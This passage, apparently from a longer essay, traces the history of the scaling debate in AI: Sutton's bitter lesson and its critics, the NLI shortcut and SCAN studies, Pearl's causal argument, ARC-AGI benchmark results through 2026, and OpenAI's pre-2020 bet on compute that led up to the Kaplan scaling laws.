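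Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. A network that assumes the symmetry of a molecule's forces rules out only wrong answers, because that symmetry has no exceptions. Rules of English grammar and maxims of chess do have exceptions, and a system that relies on them will eventually get those wrong. Rezende's explanation fits the evidence better than either Sutton's general rule or Welling's. Under it, the lesson still applies to most of language and everyday vision, where nobody has exact laws to build in.

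### History, advice and hypothesis

People use "the bitter lesson" for at least three different claims. The first is the historical claim that general methods have usually overtaken hand-built ones in AI. The second is the advice that researchers should therefore stop building knowledge of their subjects into their systems. The third, the *scaling hypothesis*, is the much stronger claim that enlarging simple neural networks, their data and their compute is enough to reach general intelligence.

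The historical claim is mostly right for games, speech and images, though the early winners were often hybrids. The advice doesn't automatically follow from it. A team that needs a working product in three years may do best to build its knowledge of the problem into the system, even if someone else's general method will win in fifteen years. The advice also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Sutton didn't insist on this in 2025, when he told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years."

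Sutton's essay praises methods that improve with computation but doesn't claim that any existing one is sufficient, so it doesn't contain the scaling hypothesis. Rogers separates a "soft" reading of the lesson, which is roughly the historical claim, from a "hard" reading, in which scale is all you need. She doubts that many language researchers seriously hold the hard version.

The essay's reputation has grown as the models have, though it doesn't mention them. In 2021, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, based at Stanford, devoted one of its standing questions to the essay (*Does it appear “building in how we think” works*) and compared the dispute to nature against nurture. One commenter on LessWrong's link to the essay (*The Bitter Lesson, an article about compute vs human*) thought it might be the most important lesson of the 2010s. In Economist Writing Every Day's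 *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026), the writer enjoys coming to the essay late because she can check its predictions against what has happened since. Its only checkable prediction is very general, which partly explains why the essay has aged so well.

### Do language models follow the lesson?

Sutton disagrees with the many people who cite the essay as a reason to build bigger language models. He told Patel that these models clearly use massive computation, but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge." He expects the supply of text to run out and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Language models would then be another example of the lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken. By 2026, he was calling them both a positive and a negative example, and estimated that skill with language makes up 20 to 25%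 of intelligence.

His deeper objection is that a language model has no goal in the world. It learns to predict what a person would say next but gets no feedback from what happens after its output, whereas an animal tries something, observes the result and adjusts. In the Sequoia interview, he stressed that a language model's weights stop changing once training ends, so it can't learn from the people who use it. He and Javed also reject synthetic data (training examples generated by a program) because people still have to decide which examples are worth having and because any simulation is tiny compared with the real world.

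Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with a language model and then train it on experience. Sutton replied that in every past case researchers could have started with human knowledge and added the scalable method later, but in practice this had always turned out badly. He thought the reason was that people got locked into the first approach, though he admitted he was speculating. AlphaGo fits this account poorly, because DeepMind started with human games and very quickly moved to a next version that didn't use them.

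Patel also pointed to language models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton answered that doing mathematics means working out the consequences of known rules, whereas the physical world has to be learned. His answer is consistent with what he says about Go, but by giving it he concedes that a model trained first on human text can go on to learn by trial and error where a computer can check the answer. How far that will extend beyond mathematics and programming is an open question, and Sutton's company depends on the approach falling short.

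OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* argues that Sutton ignores how much computation imitation saves. A system that discards what people already know has to rediscover it, which the post compares to rerunning evolution from scratch. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sutton wants machines that learn within a lifetime and does not object in principle to copying a trained one. But squirrels and babies, his favorite examples, start with brains that evolution has already shaped.

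Rogers makes the most careful case that language models don't fit the lesson. Sutton wrote about the knowledge researchers put into their systems, but didn't address the knowledge in the training data. She thinks his examples from games misled people. A Go program can easily generate any position it needs, with uniform quality. A language model has to use what people happened to write, and the quality of that text depends on why they wrote it. Synthetic text can provide more examples of a format, such as summaries, but the facts in it still have to come from another source.

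She also compares current practice with older systems, for which programmers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand. Developers now select training data to improve scores on particular benchmarks. Common patterns of language get covered almost automatically, but rare ones don't, and developers often can't tell which are missing. Since language is largely a record of human knowledge, she concludes that better models will always need new contributions from people, and that the field should find ways to credit and reward them.

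Her point about data is correct, so language models don't prove that computation alone is enough. But it does less to weaken Sutton's original argument, which was about what researchers should spend their time on. Researchers could train language models on web text that people had written for other purposes, without analyzing grammar first.

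## What did critics of deep learning argue before 2020, and how have their claims fared?

Sutton's critics objected to his advice about research, but other researchers had been arguing since late 2017 that deep learning itself had serious limits. How later results affect their claims depends on the kind of claim. Later results can show that a forecast was wrong, such as a forecast that extra compute would stop helping. A finding that one network failed one test remains true after its successors pass, though the explanation for the failure may be wrong. No new model can refute a mathematical proof, but the proof may not apply to that model.

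### Diminishing returns

*AI winter is well on its way* (2018), a blog post by Filip Piekniewski, who works on machine vision, contains the clearest prediction that scale would fail. Piekniewski took OpenAI's new chart of training compute as evidence against scaling. He wrote that image classifiers had stopped improving much at about 100 times AlexNet's compute, and that a network 1,000 times larger would apparently not be qualitatively better. In his view, extra compute helped little without far more data, which in practice was available only in simulated games.

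He was right that compute needs data. Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook reported that same month that making networks larger stopped helping when they were trained only on ImageNet. Pretraining on Instagram photographs, however, gave them a record score, so the data existed outside games. GPT-1, which was trained on books, came out two weeks after his post.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, said in December 2017 that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) opens with the remark. Gains in percentage points do shrink under a power law, so Chollet was partly right. But Google's researchers beat Facebook's ImageNet record within two years.

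Piekniewski also predicted an "AI winter", a collapse in funding like that of the 1970s. Some of his evidence was weak, such as the fact that Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, had gone from 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018. His follow-up post, *ai winter addendum* (2018), makes a better argument that a winter comes when returns fall short of investors' expectations, however useful the technology is. He thought the investment was concentrated in driverless cars, the application he considered least likely to work. Waymo has since sold driverless rides in several American cities, although he had said in advance that running them at a loss would prove nothing.

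He didn't say when the AI winter would come, so his forecast can't strictly be proven wrong. But no winter has come in the eight years since, and spending on AI has grown enormously. His claim that scaling had stopped working was wrong almost as soon as he made it.

### Shallow cues in language tests

Other critics doubted the test scores. MNLI, one of the tests used to evaluate BERT, pairs each premise with a hypothesis that crowd workers wrote to follow from the premise, contradict it, or do neither.

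Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier using only the hypothesis. It should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which gives about 35%, but it got about 53% on MNLI and 67% on SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had taken shortcuts that made the label easier to guess. To contradict a sentence, they often used words like "nobody" or "no", or wrote about a cat when the original sentence was about a dog. To write something that might be true, they often added a purpose, as the example in their instructions did ("to catch a stick").

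Gururangan and colleagues then retested three strong models on the examples their classifier had got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the full SNLI test set to 72.7% on these examples. That is still far above chance, so the model was using the premise as well as the cues.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for a different shortcut, the assumption that a premise implies any sentence made from its own words. This usually works. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 examples fit the rule and 261 break it. They wrote a new test, HANS, in which it fails half the time:

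| Premise | Hypothesis | Implied? |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | Yes |
| The judge called the lawyer. | The lawyer called the judge. | No |

Four models, including BERT, nearly always answered yes. When the right answer was no, they mostly scored under 10%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. BERT scored 0% on swaps like the one in the second row.

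Neither group predicted that larger models would fail. McCoy and colleagues attributed much of BERT's failure to the training data, because BERT could tell subjects from objects in other tests. They found that adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem. Larger pretrained models also did better on HANS later, and Lifu Tu and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such models were generalizing from the few counterexamples in the training data.

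The criticism of the tests has held up better. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the 2018 experiment on sentences written by language models and finds that classifiers can again often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, so replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't rid a test of shortcuts. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI's crowd-written ones, which suggests that different models' sentences contain similar clues to the label.

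### New combinations of known words

A person who learns the made-up verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, asked whether neural networks can do the same. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice", for example, becomes:

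LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

When they trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best got 99.8% of the rest right. They then used a training set that included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. On new commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best network got 1.2% right.

The networks' internal representations help to explain this. "Run" was close to "look" and "walk", but "jump" was not close to any other word, so what a network learned about "run twice" didn't carry over to "jump". Training on examples that combined "jump" with other words, which a person wouldn't need, fixed much of the problem. A network got 38% of the other combinations right after training on 8 different ones, and 88% after training on 32.

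Lake and Baroni claimed that networks of the time couldn't extract systematic rules. Their largest networks had two layers of 400 units, so they didn't test whether scale would help. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that Lake and Baroni's dataset, SCAN, doesn't always require the generalization it was meant to test, and that models that did well on it could do badly on the reverse task, turning actions into commands. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) still reports only 12.5% accuracy on the splits that require new rules.

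Researchers solved most of this problem with methods other than plain scaling. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a model from the GPT-3 family 14 worked examples that showed how to break a command into shorter ones and translate those in turn. The model scored over 99% on SCAN's test of longer commands. It got only 16% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, so its size wasn't enough. In 2023, Lake and Baroni themselves trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with different rules, and it combined new words about as well as people do. They had suggested this approach in 2017. The transformer still failed on commands that needed longer outputs than it had seen in training.

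### Can more data reveal causes?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, is the only critic here who argued that no amount of data would be enough. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is association (what does a symptom tell me about a disease?), the next is intervention (what happens if I take aspirin?), and the highest is the counterfactual (was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?). Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one, and passive observation provides information only from the lowest level.

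In a hypothetical example, half the patients with an illness have a mild form and half have a severe form. A fifth of the patients with the mild form take a drug, and four-fifths of those with the severe form do.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| Severe cases | 50% | 40% |
| All together | 58% | 72% |

The drug helps both groups by ten points, yet those who take it recover less often, because they were sicker to begin with. A million more records would only make the 58% and 72% more exact. Pearl's method averages over severity before comparing:

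P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity)

That gives 70% with the drug and 60% without. But it assumes that severity was set before treatment. If the drug makes mild cases severe, the 58% and 72% are the correct comparison and patients should avoid the drug. The records would be identical in both cases, so choosing the right comparison requires knowledge from outside them.

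Pearl's mathematics still holds, but he also concluded that learning from data without a causal model can't produce human-level AI, and that conclusion depends on what the data contain. Text includes reports of drug trials, repairs and failed recipes, written by people who had intervened in the world and recorded what happened. A language model trained on them observes passively, but it receives information from Pearl's second level, intervention. His example of a question that no learning machine could answer in 2018 was what would happen if we banned cigarettes. Chatbots now answer it, often sensibly, but people have written so much about smoking that this is weak evidence that chatbots can predict the effects of interventions nobody has discussed.

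Systems can also act for themselves. Pearl notes that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and a program that tries moves in an unfamiliar game does much the same. His theorem doesn't limit such a program, at least at the second level.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) questions whether AI researchers were measuring intelligence. A program can become very good at chess because its makers gave it expert knowledge or millions of games, and still be unable to learn checkers. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of what it learns. This definition implies that success achieved through more training data is weak evidence of intelligence, but not that scale will fail at any given task.

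To test for it, he published the ARC puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An invented example of such a rule is to fill every enclosed shape with red. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), systems with greatly scaled-up compute beat the first version of ARC-AGI, and Chollet's team made a harder one. The best entry in its 2025 contest scored 24%. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is based on the number of actions a person needed, taken from the second-best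 of ten first-time players. That number is divided by the number of actions the AI needed, and the result is squared and capped at 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%.

At launch, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes errors in later runs. Claude Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about key combinations as the arcade game *Breakout*.

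These failures soon became much less common. The table's scores come from The Decoder's reports and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

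ARC Prize also reported 99.9% for Astra with a second setup, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on average across all the private games, which are separate from the games in these results.

The scores of early 2026 are therefore no longer evidence of a basic limit. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, cites the "persistent difficulty" of ARC to support the argument that neural networks aren't naturally systematic, but that support was much weaker six months later.

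Not all of this is due to scale. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, with no change to the model itself, when it could keep its reasoning between moves and summarize older context instead of losing it. Nobody has published an experiment that separates the contribution of larger pretraining runs from those of longer reasoning, other training and better memory.

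Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they were general features available to every customer, and asked only that companies report settings and cost clearly. He rejects setups built for the benchmark. For example, with a hand-made setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the setup's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. This difference reflects the gap between skill and intelligence he described in 2019.

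The high scores are also open to doubt under his definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions in the game but not the computation between them, so a company can raise a model's measured efficiency by letting it think for longer. Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,000. The score also doesn't account for the enormous amount of text a model is trained on. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the earlier results, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 1,000. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also warns that ARC may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle, in which case neither the old failures nor the new scores are strong evidence about general intelligence.

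### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus made the broadest case, listing ten limits of deep learning. Among other things, he argued that it needs a lot of data, transfers poorly to new situations, handles cause and effect badly, and gives answers that people can't fully trust. He qualified nine of the ten limits with the words "thus far". He conceded that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any other technique, but he denied that deep learning alone would reach general intelligence in a world where data are limited.

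Gary Marcus illustrated deep learning's need for data with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this definition once can say whether any of their friends has a schmister, but Marcus argued that deep learning had no way to learn from a definition. He also listed questions that he believed nobody had even tried to answer with deep learning, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots now handle both examples easily.

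Language models still need large amounts of data, but they now need it in their initial training rather than for each new concept. A model can use a new word after seeing it in one sentence because it has already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Marcus's deeper worry was that networks can fill gaps within their training examples but can't go beyond them. He drew this conclusion from an experiment he ran in 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but turned 15 into 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so a network that always wrote 0 in the last place made no mistakes in training. Adding units or layers didn't help, because nothing in the data favored copying the last digit over writing 0.

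More varied data would have solved that problem, and it is largely why language models can now handle his examples. With enough text, very few questions lie outside the training data. It is harder to tell how well the models do on those few, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores are probably the best evidence that they can now manage some of them.

Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to any value of a variable. Results on the second version of ARC give his proposal some support. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a self-published 2026 paper by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. The program and the neural network that won the 2025 contest together scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which suggests that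 each solves puzzles the other misses. This doesn't show that a neural network needs such help, and averaging different systems often raises scores anyway.

Marcus's recent argument focuses more on reliability and money. In *the ai bubble is all over now baby*, he says that language models can't be reliable because they lack "world models", internal accounts of how things work, and that this unreliability will limit profits. He expects the AI boom to collapse in 2026. Opus 4.7's trouble with the paint container fits his diagnosis, though the later scores suggest that training can help. By autumn 2026 investors hadn't pulled out. Reliability is still a fair complaint, since a system can pass most tests and remain unsafe to leave unsupervised.

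## Who bet on scale before 2020, and for what reasons?

While Piekniewski and Marcus were warning about the limits of deep learning, OpenAI was trying to raise billions of dollars on the opposite assumption. Its leaders hadn't always held that view. As late as 2017, they mostly wanted more computers to help them find better algorithms, and the systems they planned to enlarge played video games.

Many of their emails became public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, later sued it. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) contains a selection that supports OpenAI's side of the case. The emails are still better evidence than later interviews, because their writers didn't yet know how the bet would turn out.

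### Sutskever changes his mind

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director and one of AlexNet's creators, told Musk in February 2016 that nobody could build human-level AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He wrote that large clusters of computers were worth having but "play a less important role."

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind, for an engineering reason. A laboratory can use extra computers to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he credited big, fast experiments with 95% of progress. Until recently a big cluster had helped only with running many experiments, so universities could compete with Google. New methods let hundreds of chips work on one experiment, making it 100 times larger than a single machine could run in a similar time. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

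In July he added an argument from history. Neural networks were among the earliest ideas in AI, and he thought they had always been right but had needed modern hardware. He thought slow computers might explain every past failure. He compared computers to particle accelerators, since no amount of cleverness helps a physicist whose accelerator is too small. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, had about 100,000.

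Sutskever's view was not yet the scaling hypothesis, because he thought several ideas were still missing, such as how to make a system curious or able to apply familiar concepts in unfamiliar situations. He expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to run the experiments. He also thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

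His dates were much too early. He wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved" and AI should consistently win programming competitions, but neither had happened by July 2020. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of at least 10,000-fold. By Nvidia's own ratings, its leading chip became about eight times faster over the next five years.

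In 2018 Sutskever's talks were still mainly about reinforcement learning and *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. The opponent is always about as good as the program, so the program always has something to learn. In the abstract of the talk *Meta Learning and Self Play*, Sutskever called the method "a way of converting compute into data." Piekniewski objected that it only worked where a computer could simulate the task.

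Answering questions after a lecture at MIT that February, Sutskever predicted that simply training bigger and deeper language models would give surprising results, according to *Ilya Sutskever*, a set of notes on the lecture. The notes' writer already knew about GPT-1, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of quotation. In November, Synced (2018) reported that Sutskever had concluded from six years of progress that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility." He didn't commit to a date, and later told Reese in *Episode 85* that nobody knew when computers would match people.

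### An older hardware forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in 1998. According to Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Moravec thought that AI research had stalled for 30 of its first 50 years because computers were too slow. He expected supercomputers to become powerful enough first, but thought their owners would reserve them for work like physics simulations. AI would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000, which he expected to match a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and a person in the 2020s.

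Moravec expected progress in AI to come when the computers it needed became cheap. AlexNet fits this forecast, since a graduate student trained it in 2012 on two GPUs with a list price of $500 each. GPT-3 fits it less well, because OpenAI decided to spend millions of dollars to train it.

His dates also depend heavily on how much computation a brain does. He put it at about 10^14 operations a second, while the median estimate that Carey used in 2018 was 10^18. The difference is about 13 doublings, or 27 years if the price of computing halves every two years.

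### Amodei's seven factors

Dario Amodei's interest in scale began with speech recognition. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he recalled joining Baidu with no experience of AI and being told to build the best speech system he could. He tried the simplest changes, such as adding layers, training for longer and using more data, and saw "very consistent patterns." A young academic who needed a new idea to make a name would have had less reason to try such simple changes.

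Amodei at first assumed that the pattern was limited to speech. Shortly before OpenAI started, Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn", and Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general. He says he then saw it in video games and robotics. GPT-1 convinced him that it held for language, because fine-tuning could adapt one model to so many tasks.

He wrote up the idea in an internal OpenAI document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that clever new techniques don't matter very much, and that he thought he had listed seven things that do:

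1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable during training

He recalled this about eight years later. The document's date is uncertain because he places it in 2017 but also says that GPT-1, released in June 2018, had just come out.

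If Amodei remembers the list of seven conditions correctly, it holds up well. Several apparent failures of scale came from neglecting one of them. For example, Google's JFT networks needed months of training, and larger versions of BERT needed a change in normalization. But having seven conditions also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a believer can nearly always blame a failure on one of them. When other people saw robotics as a counterexample, Amodei attributed the trouble to a shortage of data.

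He wasn't certain at the time, either. He told Patel that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019", he gave it about a 50% chance of being right, which he thought was much higher than most people would have given.

### Dota and a robot hand

OpenAI's own evidence for scale first came from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. In June 2017, while the team was working on a one-on-one version, Sutskever reported that a single experiment used thousands of processor cores and that adding more cores improved the program. He expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger. In August, the program beat the world's best players at the one-on-one version.

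OpenAI Five, the program for the full game, used an existing algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The program plays, compares the results of its actions with its predictions, and makes the actions that did better than predicted slightly more likely. One action may affect the result half an hour later. When OpenAI announced the program in June 2018, its researchers said that they, like most of the field, had expected such long games to need fundamentally new methods. OpenAI Five lost to professionals that August but beat the world champions in April 2019. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the team "kept waiting to hit a wall" and never seemed to.

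In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, emailed him after talking to its co-founder Sam Altman. She reported that the program's sharp improvement was making some staff worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

OpenAI used Dactyl, a robot hand, to test whether the method worked outside games. Its researchers had planned to use an algorithm better suited to robotics, but switched to PPO and much of OpenAI Five's software. They trained the network in a simulator that kept changing details such as friction and the size of the object, so that a real hand would be one more variation. The network had a memory, and Gwern describes how it learned to probe its surroundings and adjust to them as it went.

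Dactyl is weaker evidence than OpenAI Five. In June 2017 Sutskever promised at least one of three tricks within six months, including solving a Rubik's cube with one hand. The cube took until October 2019, and the hand solved the hardest scrambles only about one time in five. Both projects showed that a simple algorithm could achieve much more than its makers expected, but because they relied on simulators that could produce unlimited practice, they provided little evidence about tasks where data are scarce.

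### Paying for it

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that its leaders had realized in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Musk agreed about the cost but not about OpenAI's chances. In January 2018 he told its leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google." The same day Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, advised him that computing power was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. Karpathy's reasons were close to the scaling hypothesis. He wrote that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that rivals could quickly copy any new one, whereas nobody could match Google's budget. He thought OpenAI should attach itself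 to Tesla. Musk left the board in February, and in December he told OpenAI to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it."

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, "in addition to algorithmic innovations", and that it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Fortune (2019) pointed out that many rival laboratories belonged to cloud-computing companies and didn't have to pay market rates for server time.

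OpenAI has a legal interest in presenting compute as its reason for the change, since Musk accuses it of abandoning its mission. The 2017 emails largely support that explanation, because Sutskever was already writing about exponentially rising hardware budgets. But that September he and Brockman also admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions.

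Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) said that neural networks with increasing computing power had been behind a major advance in AI every year since 2012. To cover its costs, it wanted to license some of its technology rather than build a product, which would change its focus. Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider. In *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*, Bass (2019) described the deal as a way for Microsoft to gain a prominent cloud customer.

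*Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that became a court exhibit, gives a more urgent reason. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, judged the company to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale." He wrote that he had dismissed game-playing programs as stunts until the same laboratories used the infrastructure behind them to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate. Microsoft took about six months to train its own copy of BERT-Large, even though Google had published the design. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain why he wanted to do the OpenAI deal.

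The readable parts of Scott's email don't mention AGI, though much of it is blacked out. On this evidence, Microsoft was mainly trying to catch up with Google, which didn't require believing that scale would lead to general intelligence.

### People who moved between laboratories

Several people behind later large models had worked at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory. Amodei left it for Google and then joined OpenAI. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou co-wrote both Baidu's 2017 paper and Google's T5 paper. Mostofa Patwary, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, moved to Nvidia, where he worked on Megatron-LM with Bryan Catanzaro, a member of the Deep Speech 2 team. Heewoo Jun, another co-author of the 2017 paper, had joined OpenAI by 2020.

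Given the author lists, it is very unlikely that Google, Nvidia or OpenAI failed to scale up because nobody there knew Baidu's results. The lists don't show, however, what the former Baidu researchers told their new colleagues.

### Did Google and DeepMind miss it?

Gwern argued in 2020 that OpenAI's rivals had the money and computers but lacked the conviction to bet on scale. In his account, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on speculation. DeepMind, Google's sister company, held a "weak scaling hypothesis", the belief that it had to find the right algorithm for each function of the brain and then scale it up. OpenAI couldn't beat a richer laboratory at that approach, so it had little to lose by betting on simple methods and scale.

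Scott reported that Google had quickly started using models like BERT in search and email, which suggests the company was focused on practical uses. But he also wrote that the ambitions of Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI were driving the design of everything from data centers to chips. The T5 team cited Sutton's bitter lesson when introducing its experiments on scale. Gwern mentions that DeepMind scaled up AlphaZero and its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and he counts Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, among the early believers in scale.

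The compute figures also weaken the contrast, since DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had already used half as much compute as GPT-3. At the end of 2019, Google's T5 was the largest of the well-known language models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and each token uses only about half of T5's parameters, so its training run took roughly 380 petaflop/s-days.

Gwern's description of DeepMind also closely matches what Sutskever believed in July 2017, when he wanted hardware to find the right algorithms. The two laboratories' views probably diverged later, as GPT-1 and GPT-2 gave OpenAI a simple method that kept improving. Google and DeepMind had each paid for very large runs by then, but OpenAI next used nearly ten times T5's compute on a single language model.

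## What did the 2020 scaling laws and GPT-3 add?

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers fitted loss against training compute and measured how best to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more data. Neither Baidu nor Rosenfeld and colleagues had done either. Four months later, the GPT-3 paper extended OpenAI's curves to a network over 100 times larger and reported abilities that no one could have predicted from the curves.

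### Three power laws for transformers

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. They fitted separate power laws for data, parameters and compute, each time making sure the other two weren't limiting the network's performance. The last two columns of this table follow from the exponents.

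| Loss measured against | Exponent | Doubling cuts loss by | Increase needed to halve loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (Baidu, words) | −0.066 | 4% | 36,000 times |
| Data (Baidu, characters) | −0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Data (OpenAI) | −0.095 | 6% | 1,500 times |
| Parameters (OpenAI) | −0.076 | 5% | 9,100 times |
| Compute (OpenAI) | −0.050 | 3% | 1 million times |

Baidu's results can be used to estimate how loss falls with compute. The best size for its word models grew as the data to the power 0.69, so if compute is proportional to data times parameters, compute grew as the data to the power 1.69. Loss fell as the data to the power −0.066, and therefore as compute to the power −0.066/1.69, or −0.039. The same calculation gives −0.053 for character models, and OpenAI's exponent of −0.050 lies between the two. The agreement is partly luck, because Baidu chose each network without regard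 to the compute it needed, while OpenAI looked for the least compute that would reach each loss.

OpenAI's data exponent is larger in magnitude than Baidu's for word-level language models, but this doesn't show that transformers learn faster from extra data than recurrent networks do. The teams used different text and split it into different units. OpenAI also trained one large network on portions of the text, whereas Baidu picked the best network for each portion. Neither team subtracted an irreducible loss.

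OpenAI's biggest improvement was to measure scaling over a wider range. Its compute curve covers eight orders of magnitude, and its parameter curve covers six. Its data curve covers only a little over two orders of magnitude, not much more than the 400-fold range of Baidu's word models.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that a transformer's shape has little effect on its loss. A wide 6-layer network came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. This let OpenAI mostly avoid the compute-intensive searches that Baidu had needed. They also found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones.

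### How to spend a larger budget

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. A laboratory with 100 times the compute should therefore train a network about 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text.

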